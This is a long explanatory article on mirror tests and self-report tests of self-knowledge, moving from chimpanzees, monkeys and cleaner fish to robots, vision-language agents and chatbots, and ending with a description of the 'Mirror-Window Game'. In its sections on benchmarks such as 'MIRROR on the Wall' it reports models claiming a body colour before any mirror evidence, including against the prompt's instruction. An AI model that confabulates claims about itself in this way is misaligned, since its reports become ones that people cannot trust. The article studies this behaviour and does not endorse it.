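# Mirror tests and self-report tests of self-knowledge in AI systems

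## What do mirror tests and self-report tests measure in animals and people?

Mirror tests and self-report tests are two kinds of experiment on self-knowledge. In a mirror test, an experimenter shows a subject its own image, or something it has produced, and watches whether the subject treats it as its own. In a self-report test, the experimenter asks the subject about its own knowledge, states or likely behaviour and checks the answer. In an opt-out test, which is similar but doesn't require the subject to use words, the subject may decline a question, and its choices show how confident it is. Psychologists built these tests for apes, monkeys, infants and adult humans. AI researchers have since adapted them to robots and to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

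Animal researchers can't directly observe a chimpanzee's idea of itself, so they have spent more than fifty years arguing about confounds, meaning things other than the tested ability that could produce the same result. These disputes carried over to AI along with the tests, and many of the confounds have close counterparts there.

### Gallup's mark test

The psychologist Gordon Gallup published the first mark test in 1970. As he recounted in *Self-Recognition in Primates* (1977), he put each young, wild-born chimpanzee in a small cage in an otherwise empty room with a full-length mirror for ten days. At first the chimpanzees bobbed, vocalised and threatened, as they do when they meet a stranger. After two or three days this behaviour faded, and they began to groom parts of their bodies that they could not see directly, pick food from between their teeth, and blow bubbles and make faces at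 the mirror.

Many animals go through a stage that researchers call contingency testing, between threatening their reflection and using it to groom themselves. The animal makes odd or repeated movements, such as waving a hand while watching the mirror, apparently to check whether the image follows. CARTA's *Self-Recognition of Mirror Reflection*, a short overview from a research centre on human origins, lists this as a regular step toward self-inspection.

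Gallup worried that others would not share his interpretation, so he added a stricter test. He anaesthetised each chimpanzee, took the mirror away, and painted the top of one eyebrow ridge and the top half of the opposite ear with a bright red dye. The chimpanzee could not see the marks without a mirror, and it could not smell or feel the dye, which Gallup had tried on his own skin some days before. Once the animal had recovered, he counted how often it touched the marks without the mirror. When he brought the mirror back, touches to the marks rose more than 25-fold, and some chimpanzees looked at or sniffed the fingers they had used, although the dye had long since dried.

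Counting touches without a mirror matters because chimpanzees touch their faces anyway. Gallup also marked several chimpanzees that had never seen a mirror. They ignored the dye and treated the reflection as another animal, so seeing a red mark is not enough to make a chimpanzee touch its face, and the first group must have learned something during its ten days with a mirror. Later experimenters added a sham mark, a colourless spot applied in the same way as the coloured one. If the animal responds to the sham too, the handling caused the response.

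In 1994 the psychologist Cecilia Heyes proposed that the anaesthetic could also explain the result. She suggested that the chimpanzees were still groggy during the count without a mirror and returned to their usual rate of face-touching as the drug wore off, which happened to be when the mirror reappeared. Gallup, Anderson and Shillito replied in *The Mirror Test* that her account predicts touching to increase gradually throughout the mirror session, whereas chimpanzees touch the marks at once and then lose interest. Chimpanzees also touch the marked brow and ear far more than the unmarked ones, and they have passed in studies where experimenters marked them secretly, without any drug. This evidence seems to rule out the anaesthetic as the explanation for chimpanzees.

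### Which animals pass

Chimpanzees and orangutans pass the mirror test in many studies. Gorillas mostly do not, though one that had lived among people from an early age is claimed to have passed. Monkeys fail, some even after long exposure to mirrors. Gallup gave one crab-eating macaque over 2,400 hours with a mirror over five months and saw no convincing sign that it recognized itself. Some human infants pass at around 18 months, and most do by age two. Outside the primates, *The ability of teleost fishes to recognize individual faces*, a 2024 review, lists dolphins, the Asian elephant, the Eurasian magpie and the house crow as animals that pass.

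These lists depend largely on who compiles them. CARTA counts the cotton-top tamarin, a small South American monkey, among the species that have passed. Gallup and his co-authors object that the tamarins in the 1995 study behind the claim never touched the marks, and that the same team later failed to replicate the result.

The most awkward case is the cleaner wrasse, a small reef fish that eats parasites off the skin of larger fish and so has good reason to notice spots. In *If a fish can pass the mark test, what are the implications*, Kohda, Hotta and colleagues (2019) gave ten wrasse a mirror. Seven attacked their reflection, but the attacks stopped within a week. Meanwhile, the fish began making brief, strange movements close to the mirror, such as swimming upside down, about 36 times an hour on the third and fourth days. They never did this towards a real fish behind a clear divider.

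The team then injected a small brown spot, made to resemble a parasite, under the skin of the head or throat. Fish have no hands and remove things from their skin by scraping, so the researchers watched for scraping. They compared fish with no mark, a transparent injection, a brown mark without a mirror, and a brown mark with a mirror. Later results were stronger. *Further evidence for the capacity of mirror self-recognition in cleaner fish* (Kohda, Sogawa and colleagues, 2022) reported that all 14 new fish scraped their throats after being given a brown mark there, and only when a mirror was present. In a further experiment, published in 2023 as *Cleaner fish recognize self in a mirror via self-face recognition like humans*, all ten fish did so.

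The expert reviewers of the 2019 paper disagreed, and the journal published it with a note saying so and a companion essay, *Fish, mirrors, and a gradualist perspective on self-awareness*. According to the essay, seeing self-inspection in a fish that turns its marked side to the glass takes a generous reading, and calling the upside-down swimming a test of the mirror is speculation. Kohda and colleagues conceded in 2019 that the fish may feel the injection, so sight and touch together might cause the scraping. They also cite a figure of about 65% for human infants who pass by 18 months. Many toddlers therefore fail a test that the wrasse can pass, which means either that the fish recognizes itself better than they do or that passing measures something narrower than the test's supporters thought.

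### A concept of self, or a learned match

Gallup holds that passing the mirror test reveals a concept of self, because an animal must already have some idea of itself to work out whose face is in the mirror. Gallup and colleagues also argue that an animal that can make itself the object of its own attention can use its own experience as a model of what others know and want. They therefore expect species that fail the test to show no intentional deception, gratitude or sympathy.

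The simpler interpretation requires only that the animal learn to match the movement it sees with the movement it feels. The animal moves its arm, feels it move, and sees a matching movement in the mirror. After enough repetitions, it treats the image as a display of its own body. A person does much the same when guiding a hand behind a cupboard by watching it on a phone screen. On this interpretation, a chimpanzee that reaches for its brow has learned to use the mirror to get information about its brow, but need not have any thought about who it is.

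To illustrate the lean reading, Robert Epstein and colleagues trained pigeons in 1981 to peck at marks on their own bodies in a mirror test. Gallup and his co-authors answer that Epstein's team drilled the birds in the response that the test counts, which is like teaching someone the answers to an IQ test, and that the pigeons never went on to preen in front of the mirror. The objection is fair for the pigeons but weaker against some later experiments on rhesus monkeys, which Kohda and colleagues cite. Monkeys that had shown no self-directed behaviour with mirrors alone began to show it after training that paired what they saw with what they felt on their skin. If monkeys that fail differ from those that pass only in their practice at matching sight to touch, then passing seems to depend on that match and may not require a concept of self. A defender of Gallup can say that the training only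 gave the monkeys a way to express a self-concept they already had. But then the long record of failures by untrained monkeys is no longer evidence that they lack one.

Before they had any experience of mirrors, wrasse attacked photographs of themselves and of strangers. After living with a mirror and passing the mark test, they were much less aggressive towards their own photograph than towards a stranger's. Matching movements cannot directly explain this change, because a photograph does not move when the fish moves. The fish must have remembered a face. It is less clear whether they remembered it as their own, because an animal may also stop attacking a face it has lived beside for days without incident.

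Failing a mirror test is even weaker evidence about self-knowledge than passing one. Gallup mentions adults who were blind from birth and gained their sight through surgery. At first they responded to their reflection as if it were another person. These adults had a concept of themselves but had not yet learned how mirrors work. Upbringing matters too. CARTA reports that infants who have more face-to-face exchanges with their parents pass earlier.

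Animals can fail the mirror test because of their senses, their bodies or a lack of interest in the mark. Gallup chose a dye with no smell so that a chimpanzee could find it only by sight. A species that tells individuals apart mainly by smell gets nothing useful from such a mark, or from the mirror, whatever it knows about itself. An animal with flippers may see the mark but be unable to reach it, and another animal may see it and not care. Experimenters can rule out some of these explanations. When monkeys ignored marks on their faces, Gallup and others put marks on their wrists and bellies, which the monkeys could see directly, and the monkeys responded to those. After a check like this, a failure is stronger evidence that the animal doesn't recognize itself, but most species have never been checked this way.

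### Declining a memory test

The mark test concerns the body. To find out whether an animal knows anything about its own memory, researchers let it refuse an exam.

In *Rhesus monkeys know when they remember*, Robert Hampton (2001) tested two male rhesus monkeys. On each trial, a monkey saw a picture, which then disappeared for a delay. During training, Hampton had lengthened this delay until the monkeys scored above chance but well below perfect. After the delay, on two-thirds of the trials, the monkey could choose to take a memory test or decline it. If it took the test, it had to pick out the picture it had seen, and it received a favourite food if it was right. If it declined, it was guaranteed a less preferred food. On the remaining third of the trials, Hampton offered only the test.

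Those compulsory tests make the result interpretable. If a monkey that would get 70 out of every 100 tests right declines 30 of them at random, it will get about 49 of the other 70 right, which is still 70%. Its score on chosen tests can rise above its score on compulsory ones only if it tends to decline the tests it would have failed. Hampton's monkeys did score higher on the tests they chose, so their choices tracked whether they remembered.

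In *Multiple demonstrations of metacognition in nonhumans* (2009), Hampton argued that animals might pass tests of metacognition without monitoring their own minds. His example was the first such experiment, which J. David Smith and colleagues ran with a dolphin in 1995. The dolphin heard a tone and pressed one paddle if the pitch was exactly 2,100 hertz and another if it was lower. A third paddle let it swap the trial for an easy one. It used the third paddle mostly for tones just under 2,100 hertz, where it made most of its mistakes. The dolphin may have known when it was unsure, but it could also have learned to press the third paddle for those tones because they had most often left it without a reward, just as an animal learns to avoid a bad feeding spot. According to this associative objection, the animal may respond to hard stimuli, which an observer could also identify, without consulting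 its own state of mind.

The objection also has subtler forms. An animal that does not know the answer tends to hesitate, and it could learn to decline whenever it notices itself hesitating. Alternatively, the response options may compete, so that the animal presses the decline button by default when it has no strong pull towards any answer.

Hampton designed the 2001 experiment with these possibilities in mind. His monkeys had to accept or decline the test before its pictures appeared, so they had nothing to hesitate over yet and no answer competed with the decline option. He used new pictures every day so that the monkeys could not learn which ones were hard. On some trials he left out the picture at the start, so there was nothing to remember, and the monkeys overwhelmingly declined. When he varied the delay, they declined more often after long gaps than after short ones. *Are there Metacognitivists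 in the Fox Hole?*, a later paper about an Arctic fox, notes in its summary of the monkey work that matching got worse as the delay grew, but that the monkeys still did well at long delays if they could decline.

Hampton tentatively concluded that introspection was the most likely remaining explanation. He noted that a monkey might instead recognise some general bodily condition, such as alertness or posture, that goes along with having paid attention to the picture. Templer and Hampton (2011) later found, in *Rhesus monkeys (Macaca mulatta) show robust evidence for memory awareness*, that six monkeys transferred the decline response to three new conditions. *Metacognition in nonhuman primates*, a 2024 review, reports strong evidence that rhesus monkeys can monitor at least some of their memories. In the studies Hampton reviewed, pigeons had not reliably shown any similar ability.

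Hampton's review also distinguishes between two ways of judging what you know, and this distinction matters more for AI than any result about monkeys. Suppose a colleague asks whether you remember the title of B. F. Skinner's first book. You have to try to recall it, which nobody else can do for you. Then a friend asks whether you could answer a six-year-old's question about psychology. If you are a psychologist, you say yes and are probably right, but your friend could have given the same answer just from knowing your job. Both answers are correct judgements about your own knowledge, but only the first rests on privileged access, which is knowledge of oneself that is more reliable than what an outsider could infer from the same evidence with the same effort.

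### What people say about themselves

Researchers can ask adult humans questions instead of having them press buttons. A self-report is a person's or model's answer to a question about its own knowledge, states or behaviour, and much of psychology and medicine depends on such answers. *Telling More Than We Can Know*, a 1977 paper by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, made people's explanations of their own behaviour look much less trustworthy.

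In their best-known demonstration, Nisbett and Wilson laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a shop and asked passers-by which was the best. People chose the pair furthest to the right almost four times as often as the pair furthest to the left. They explained their choices by talking about the stockings, and nobody mentioned position. When the interviewer asked directly whether position might have influenced them, virtually all of them said no. Nisbett and Wilson guessed that shoppers looked from left to right and held off from choosing the early pairs out of a habit of shopping around.

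A confabulation is a confident account of oneself with no evidence behind it. Nisbett and Wilson thought such accounts come from common ideas about why people do things. They compared what participants in various experiments said had influenced them with what outsiders guessed would influence a person in that position. The two sets of answers largely agreed, even where both were wrong. If the participants had been looking inward, they should have done better than the outsiders, so it seems more likely that both groups drew on the same common ideas.

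Nisbett and Wilson's finding concerns the causes of behaviour and judgement. They accepted that people know plenty about what they are currently attending to, feeling or planning. Someone is in a much better position to report that her tooth hurts than to explain why she picked the stockings on the right. People can also give a true report without introspecting, because a common theory about people is often correct about the person who applies it.

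### Four things that are easy to run together

Self-recognition is the ability to distinguish oneself from others, or one's own output from theirs. Metacognition is the ability to monitor one's own knowledge or mental states and use the result to guide behaviour. Rhesus monkeys show that these abilities are separate, because they pass Hampton's metacognition test but fail Gallup's mirror test without special training.

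Introspection is narrower than metacognition. It means forming a correct report about an internal state in a way that depends on that state. The shoppers were not introspecting in this sense, because their reports about themselves would have been the same whatever had gone on in their heads. A student who revises the longest chapter first is using metacognition to manage her learning, but she does not need introspection because she can look at the page numbers.

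Mirror tests and self-report tests bear on self-recognition, metacognition and introspection. Touching a brow or pressing a decline button doesn't show whether an animal is conscious, in the sense of having any experience at all. In people, consciousness goes closely with introspection, but Hampton allowed that introspection might not require it. Inferring consciousness from the test results requires a theory that connects it to these abilities, and that theory would be open to dispute.

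Metacognition also needs two kinds of score. In *Metacognition in LLMs*, a survey of research on language models, Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) distinguish sensitivity from calibration. Sensitivity is how well a subject's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones, and calibration is how closely its stated confidence matches how often it is right. A student who says she is 80% sure of every answer, and gets 80% of them right, has perfect calibration but no sensitivity, because her confidence doesn't help identify which answers to check. Liu and colleagues add that researchers have not agreed on what metacognition means for a language model, and that many papers use the word for little more than a model reviewing and revising its own output.

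### How a language model produces text

A language model is a large neural network that predicts what comes next in a text. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network then uses the tokens so far to compute, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. The software picks one, usually by a random draw weighted by these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Repeating these steps produces long answers, as well as the intermediate reasoning that many current models write before they answer.

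The probability that the model assigns to a possible next token is its token probability. Entropy is a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability over the options:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the probability of each option, and the sum runs over all of them. A model that puts nearly all its probability on one token has an entropy close to zero, and one that divides its probability equally among eight tokens has an entropy of three bits. Low entropy means the prediction is confident, but it may still be wrong. Researchers with access to these numbers can measure a model's uncertainty directly, which Hampton could not do with his monkeys, and compare it with what the model says or with its decision to hand a question over to someone else.

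The network is trained in two broad stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text. Much of that text was written by people describing their own minds, so the model can talk fluently about its inner life whether or not it monitors its own internal states. In post-training, developers turn the model into an assistant by training it on examples of good replies and rewarding the kinds of answers they want, including what they want it to say about itself.

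Chatbot developers also use a chat template, a set of markers that separate the system's text (the developer's standing instructions) from the user's and the assistant's. The model receives the entire conversation, including the markers, as a single sequence of tokens, and normally has no other record of its earlier replies. Anyone who controls that sequence can therefore write a reply and place it in the assistant's turn, where the template labels it as the model's own words. Researchers call such text a prefill.

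## Can a robot or a vision-language agent use a mirror to learn about its own body?

Roboticists have put robots in front of mirrors since at least the 2000s, and several have passed some version of the mark test. Steels and Spranger (2008), in *The robot in the mirror*, used autonomous robots to study body image, the internal picture of their own body that people use to control their movements and name actions. Pipitone and Chella (2021), in *Robot passes the mirror test*, gave a robot a kind of inner speech. Their program turns sensor signals into symbols, which the robot reasons about in a dialogue with itself to infer whether the robot in the mirror is itself.

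In *Robot in the mirror*, Hoffmann, Wang and colleagues (2020) placed a small humanoid robot called Nao at a fixed distance from a mirror. They collected 800 pictures of its reflection and trained a neural network to predict the picture from the angles of the robot's head. Then they stuck a post-it note on the robot's face. The training pictures didn't include the note, so the network's prediction differed from the real reflection where the note was.

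A plain comparison of the two pictures works badly, because eyes and patches of reflected light also differ from the prediction. The researchers therefore measured how wrong the network usually was at each pixel, and how much that error varied. They scored each pixel of a new picture as follows:

saliency = (|I − Î| − μ) / σ²

Here, I is the pixel's actual brightness, Î is the predicted brightness, μ is the usual size of the error at that pixel and σ² is the variance of that error. A high score means the pixel is much further from the prediction than normal. When the researchers left out the variance in tests on simulated images, many parts of the face scored highly and the program could no longer isolate the mark.

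To teach the robot to reach for the note, the researchers moved its head and arm by hand into positions where it touched marks in different places. They recorded five joint angles each time and trained a second network to convert a mark's location in the picture into those angles. The robot could then touch a new note by itself.

This program does not identify whose face is in the mirror. Hoffmann and colleagues say that they assumed the robot could identify itself and that they engineered the reaching. If someone replaced the mirror with clear glass and put an identical robot behind it, with a note on its face and its head at the same angle, Nao would presumably still reach for its own face.

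Some other roboticists have worked on the missing step by treating the body as whatever moves when the robot sends a command. In a study that Hoffmann and colleagues describe, a robot waved its hand rhythmically and picked out the pixels that moved with the same period as its wrist. This is an engineered form of contingency testing, in which animals move in front of a mirror and check whether the reflection moves with them.

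Haikonen (2007), in *Reflections of Consciousness*, argued that very simple machinery can pass the mirror test, so a pass alone does not demonstrate self-consciousness. Nao's result supports this argument. It also gives some support to the lean reading of the animal results, because Nao needed only a learned prediction and a learned map to its joints to touch the mark. But the engineers included those parts because the test required them. Gallup's result was interesting because his chimpanzees touched the dye although nobody had taught them to. To find out whether an artificial system can work out what a mirror is for, researchers need to test a system that nobody built to pass the mirror test.

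### Giving fewer hints

Vision-language models are better candidates. They take images and text as input and answer in text, and their developers train them for general use. If a program repeatedly gives such a model images from a camera and carries out the action the model chooses, the model becomes an agent that can move a body around.

In *MirrorBench*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026) gave 18 of these models a simulated mark test. Each scene contains a body with a mark on it, a mirror in front of the body, and a hand that the model can move in six directions. The model succeeds if it brings the hand close enough to the mark within the step limit.

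The scenes stay the same in every version of the test, but the prompt contains fewer hints each time. In the easiest version, the prompt mentions the mirror and explains how to reason about it. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best here, reaching the mark in half of the scenes. Without the explanation, Gemini succeeded in only 9% of scenes, and the best model, GPT-4.1, in 27%. When the prompt also didn't mention the mirror, all 18 models scored zero. In the hardest version, the prompt no longer says that the mark is on the model's own body. Gemini succeeded in 3% of scenes, hardly different from the 1.5% achieved by an agent that moved at random. People who had the same pictures and controls succeeded every time.

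Many of the smaller models did worse than random movement. Guo and colleagues explain that a model can steer the hand towards the body in the mirror instead of the body in front of it, and keep going the wrong way. The test also leaves little time to discover the mistake, because each model gets only ten steps more than the shortest route needs, whereas Gallup's chimpanzees had ten days with a mirror.

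### A mirror and three cubes

*MIRROR on the Wall* (Ziliotto, Beneduce and colleagues, 2026) removes the need for a precise reach. The agent is a humanoid robot in a simulated room with a mirror and three coloured cubes. The model sees through the robot's eyes but never sees its body directly. It has to find the mirror, work out what colour its body is, walk to the cube of that colour and declare that it has finished.

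At every step, the model receives the current image, its position and a short written record of what it has just done. It can move forward or back, turn 30 degrees left or right, or finish. It also fills in a short form that includes its reasoning and an entry called "identification", where the researchers look for a colour. The episode ends when the model finishes or after 100 steps.

The researchers ran eight models in five conditions:

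- With the mirror: the room as described above, with no label or conventional frame to mark out the mirror.
- Without the mirror: the same room and the same instructions, but no reflection anywhere.
- False colour: the mirror is present, but the prompt opens by telling the model that it is a robot of some other colour.
- Other robots: between one and six other robots, possibly of the same colour, move around and appear both directly and in the mirror.
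- Occlusion: clutter and moving robots partly block the reflection, and the model ends by naming its colour instead of choosing a cube.

An episode counts as a success if the final cube, or the final colour under occlusion, is correct. It counts as mirror consultation if the mirror came into view before the model finished. The confabulation rate is the share of episodes in which the model named a colour for itself before seeing the mirror, or without ever seeing it. This measure depends only on timing, so even a correct guess counts as confabulation.

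Each model had 21 episodes in each condition. The table gives counts for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Google's Gemma4 26B, calculated from the rates that Ziliotto and colleagues report.

| Condition | Sonnet 4.6: successes | Sonnet 4.6: mirror in view | Sonnet 4.6: early colour claim | Gemma4 26B: successes | Gemma4 26B: mirror in view | Gemma4 26B: early colour claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
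| With the mirror | 19 | 20 | 13 | 12 | 21 | 4 |
| Without the mirror | 11 | 0 | 21 | 2 | 0 | 9 |
| False colour | 3 | 21 | 8 | 6 | 14 | 4 |
| Other robots | 14 | 21 | 10 | 4 | 20 | 8 |
| Occlusion | 10 | 21 | 0 | 1 | 17 | 1 |

### What Sonnet did without a mirror

With the mirror, Sonnet chose the right cube in 19 of 21 episodes, the highest success rate of the eight models (0.905). An agent that picked one of the three cubes at random would average seven correct choices in 21 episodes, and its chance of getting 19 or more would be less than one in ten million.

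The mirror may not explain all 19 successes. Without one, Sonnet still chose the right cube in 11 episodes (0.524). It also named a colour for itself in every episode (a confabulation rate of 1.00), although the prompt told it not to invent visual evidence. Random choice would produce 11 or more successes about one time in 18, and Sonnet had the highest score of eight models, so luck is a reasonable explanation. The other possibility is that something else in the room revealed the colour.

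The results with the mirror make that second possibility harder to dismiss. In 13 of those episodes, Sonnet named a colour before the mirror came into view. The mirror appeared in all but one of the 21 episodes, and it followed a wrong first claim in only three, so at least nine of the 13 early claims must have been right. Guessing among the three cube colours would give four or five. Either the room contains another clue, in which case the success rate overstates how much Sonnet relied on the mirror, or the software registers the mirror later than the model can see it, in which case the confabulation rate is too high. A delay in the software can't explain the 11 successes in a room with no mirror.

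The mirror accounts for about 12 of Sonnet's 19 successes if the baseline is random choice, and for eight if the baseline is Sonnet's own record without a mirror. The second estimate is more conservative because it allows for anything else in the room that may have helped.

Without the mirror, most of the other models scored well below the one third expected from guessing. In many of these episodes, the model never chose a cube. Gemma4 26B chose one in only seven of 21 episodes and got two right, about what guessing would produce. The other 14 were scored as failures, although the model was instructed to keep exploring if it was uncertain, which was the correct thing to do in a room with no mirror.

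The confabulation rate and the time taken help to distinguish caution from error. Gemini 2.5 Pro finished after about 15 steps on average and claimed a colour in 95% of episodes without a mirror. GPT 5.1 explored for about 98 steps and claimed one in 38%. But some of the pressure to confabulate came from the prompt, which still instructed the model to identify its colour "using mirror evidence", required an identification at every step, and did not mention "unknown" as an acceptable entry.

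### A false colour, other robots and a blocked view

When the prompt gave Sonnet a false colour, its success rate fell to 0.143 (three of 21 episodes). Sonnet still looked at the mirror, which was in view for about 37 steps per episode, compared with 22 in the ordinary mirror condition. But it named its true colour at some point in only six episodes. In eight episodes, it claimed a wrong colour before seeing the mirror, and it later named the right one in only one of those.

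Ziliotto and colleagues interpret this as a failure to prioritize vision over language, but it could also reflect obedience, because the false statement was in the developer's standing instructions, which post-training teaches models to follow. A line such as "You are a red robot" can also be read as assigning a role. A model that accepts the role may correctly see a blue robot in the mirror and conclude that it is a different robot. GPT 5.1 chose the right cube in 11 episodes with or without the false statement, so the statement's effect varies a lot between models. Putting the same falsehood somewhere less authoritative, such as on a sign on the wall, would help to distinguish obedience from poor self-identification.

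Sonnet coped better with other robots in the room and succeeded in 14 of 21 episodes (0.667). In ten episodes it named a colour before seeing the mirror, and nine of those first claims were wrong. In all nine, it named the right colour at some point after the mirror came into view. This is probably the study's best evidence that the reflection changed what Sonnet reported about itself, because its early claims were almost all wrong.

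The researchers surrounded the agent with similar robots in this condition so that it would have to move and check which reflection moved with it. But none of the measures records whether a model did so, and it may not have needed to. Anyone who stands squarely in front of a flat mirror sees their own reflection directly opposite, so an agent could pick out the robot that faces it head-on without any test movements.

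When the reflection was partly blocked, Sonnet identified its own colour in ten of 21 episodes (0.476), and no other model scored above 0.24. Ziliotto and colleagues conclude that self-identification breaks down under this occlusion. But they prompted the model only to explore the room and observe the other robots, not to report its own colour. In most failures, the model did not commit to any colour, so a low score may mean that it could not see its reflection well enough or that it did not infer that it should report its colour. Sonnet's ten successes are fairly impressive, since a random choice among the ten colour labels would be right about twice in 21 episodes.

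### Why Gemma saw the mirror and still failed

In the ordinary mirror condition, Gemma4 26B had the mirror in view in all 21 episodes but chose the right cube in only 12 (0.571). Ziliotto and colleagues treat this as a failure to extract and use the information in the reflection. Their supplementary figures suggest that much of the shortfall came from running out of steps. Gemma named its correct colour at some point in 19 episodes, but it ran out of steps in six of the 21. It chose the right cube in 12 of the 15 episodes it finished.

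Naming the right colour once is a generous criterion, since a model that keeps changing its answer will eventually get it right. Even so, Gemma seems to have had more trouble getting to the cube than reading its colour from the mirror. Ministral 3 14B, a small model from the French company Mistral, is a more extreme case. It named the right colour in 14 episodes but finished only three and succeeded in two. Results on a mirror test that requires walking depend partly on how well the agent walks, and the mark test has a similar limitation because the subject must be able to reach the mark.

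The larger Gemma4 31B also succeeded in 12 episodes, but in five of them it chose the right cube without having seen the mirror. The smaller Gemma model usually read the mirror but often failed to finish, so the two models got the same score for different reasons.

With 21 episodes per cell, most of the success rates have a standard error of about 0.1. That is precise enough to conclude that Sonnet did far better than chance with a mirror, but not to say confidently that it is better than Qwen 3.6 Plus, which scored 0.714.

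### What the models already know about mirrors

A chimpanzee has to learn what a mirror does by using one, whereas a vision-language model has been trained on a vast number of pictures and texts, many of which show or describe mirrors. Ziliotto and colleagues acknowledge that leaving the mirror unlabelled cannot remove this knowledge. Their prompts also contain a large hint, because every one mentions a mirror or a mirrored room. In the tests by Guo and colleagues, models almost never succeeded when the prompt stopped mentioning the mirror. Those were mostly older models doing a harder physical task, so Sonnet might do better without the hint, but neither benchmark tested Sonnet without it.

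An agent can legitimately use general knowledge of mirrors, as people do, but this changes what a pass means. A model can solve the cube task by inferring that the robot opposite the camera must be the one carrying it, and then identifying that robot's colour. Another model could do the same from a recording of the images. If the second model did equally well, the agent's success would show skill at interpreting reflections but give no reason to credit it with special knowledge of itself.

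The agent also cannot feel itself move, so it cannot match felt movement with seen movement, as animals that use mirrors may do. It has only the image and a written record of its last action, and anyone else can see both.

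## Can a chatbot recognise its own conversation when it is shown back to it?

Many chatbots accept pictures, so a screenshot of the chat window can act as a mirror, showing the model what it has just written. In 2024, Josh Whiton used this as an informal mirror test that spread widely on Twitter. *A Turing Test for Self-Awareness* (2024), a preprint that criticises the test, credits the idea to an earlier Twitter user, nielsrolf.

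Whiton took a screenshot of the chat window, uploaded it to the same chat and asked the model to describe it. After each reply, he repeated the process with a new screenshot that included the reply. A model might at first describe a chat between some user and some AI assistant. Whiton counted it as a pass when the model identified the screenshot as its own current conversation, for example by calling the text its own. Most of the models he tried passed quickly.

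Scoring these conversations took some judgement. Claude Opus, an Anthropic model, repeatedly left a large block of its own earlier text out of its descriptions. When Whiton pressed it, Opus described the text, attributed it to the AI assistant, apologised, and explained that repeating what it had already told him had seemed redundant. Whiton took this explanation as a sign of unusual intelligence. But Opus may simply have misread the picture and, like Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers, produced a plausible reason when asked. Calling something "mine" is also weak evidence of self-recognition, since Sonnet 4.6 named a colour for its robot body even in rooms with no mirror. Whiton's results come from a few conversations with models that developers have long since replaced, and are mainly of historical interest.

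### Making words appear in the picture

In *ChatGPT can learn indirect control*, Raymond D (2024) tested whether ChatGPT could control the image it was shown as well as describe it. He told the model that he would send an image with every message, following a secret rule, and challenged it to make the image contain the names of the seven days of the week. The rule was that he always sent a screenshot of the current chat window, so ChatGPT only had to write the names in a reply for them to appear in the next image. He also told it that he wasn't asking it to create an image, because otherwise it gave him advice on making one or tried to generate one.

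After the first picture, ChatGPT treated the image as fixed and suggested editing it. After the second, it said something else might be going on and asked for a hint. After the third, it identified the rule. It succeeded in three of four attempts.

This test is closer to an animal's contingency testing than Whiton's, because the model has to connect what it does with what it sees. But any reply that lists the days wins, whatever the reason. One reader saw ChatGPT win by accident when it spelled out the weekdays while telling him to use an image editor. Another objected that ChatGPT can only act by writing text, so writing the requested words is the obvious thing to try. Researchers could measure how much of the success rate comes from luck by sending unrelated pictures and counting how often the model writes the days anyway.

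A model can also learn to control the image without understanding what it is. When a reader tried the game on Claude Opus, the model got the days into the image within two exchanges. It said that text from its messages gets added to the next image, but never mentioned that the images were screenshots of the conversation.

### The name beside the message

Raymond D changed his post's answer from "yes" to "it's complicated" after two further checks. Someone pointed out that ChatGPT seemed to fail when the screenshot showed its latest reply without the "ChatGPT" label. Raymond D then sent it screenshots of a parallel conversation, and it identified those as its own too. He concluded that ChatGPT's apparent self-recognition came mostly from recognising its own name.

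The parallel conversation provides the stronger evidence against self-recognition. ChatGPT accepted text as its own even though it had not written it in that chat, so it can't have been carefully comparing the picture with its own messages. This is like replacing a chimpanzee's mirror with a window onto another chimpanzee and finding that the first one still grooms itself as if it were looking at its reflection.

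Other readers had more success without the label. One sent pictures of the message text alone, and ChatGPT understood the game in one of three attempts. Another pasted in the text without any name or picture and reported that GPT-4 solved the game consistently. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a later model, solved it on the first try both with the names visible and with them cropped out. So some models didn't need the label, but these trials don't show whether Sonnet would have rejected a parallel conversation.

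*A Turing Test for Self-Awareness* describes a stricter way to control for labels. Its author used software that let the model write the lines marked "User" while he wrote the lines marked "System", and then asked the model which speaker it had been. The preprint compares the labels to masks, because a person wearing a mask still knows who is moving her arms. Neither of the two models he tested, a small Llama 3 model and GPT-3.5, could reliably identify its own part. Their guesses depended instead on how he worded the question, and a model tended to choose "System" if he told it that it was a language model and "User" if he told it that it was a subject in an experiment.

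The preprint treats this as evidence that the models lack self-awareness, but the comparison with a mask is unfair. The masked person can feel her arms move, while a language model has no separate memory of writing its lines. If the labels are misleading, it has to rely on clues in the text, such as style. The failures therefore show only that these two older models couldn't identify themselves from such clues.

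### Does matching count as recognition?

In a simpler, text-only version of the screenshot test, the tester pastes the model's last reply back as a user message, without comment. In informal trials in 2025, several models, including Claude 3.5 Haiku, pointed out that the user had repeated the model's words.

Critics object that a chatbot can pass this test just by comparing two pieces of text. The chat template marks the earlier copy as the assistant's, so the model only has to detect that the new message matches it. A short program could store its last output, compare it with the next input and print "That's what I just wrote" when they match, but nobody would credit it with self-knowledge.

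Defenders reply that animals match things too. People recognise their mothers by matching a face to a memory, and we still count that as recognition. A programmer would have to write a matching rule for the short program, but nobody wrote one for the chatbot. Defenders add that the template tells the model who sent each message but not that the two messages have the same content, so the model has to detect that itself.

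The defenders are right that matching does not disqualify a subject, since the lean reading of Gallup's results also relies on it. But it matters what the subject matches and what it learns from the match. A chimpanzee can draw on felt movement, which no onlooker shares, and the mirror shows it a mark that it could not otherwise have seen. In the pasting test, both copies of the text are visible in the transcript, so another model given that transcript could identify the repeated words equally well, and the chatbot learns nothing new about itself. The test does show that a model can keep track of the assistant's words and use "I" correctly for them, but this doesn't require privileged access. It does not settle how the model represents the role markers internally.

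### The Mirror-Window Game

The Mirror-Window Game avoids the label problem by putting the model's words and another source's words under the same label. On each turn, the model writes one token, usually a word or a symbol. A program then displays two tokens, marked Source 1 and Source 2, inside the assistant's turn. One source, the mirror, repeats the model's token, and the other, the window, shows a token from elsewhere. The program randomly assigns the numbers at the start and keeps them fixed for the whole game.

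According to the prompt, the model can write "1" or "2" to guess which source is its own, or write anything else to continue. It must guess exactly once, by the twentieth turn. The program does not save the model's reply separately, so the model has to infer which token it wrote.

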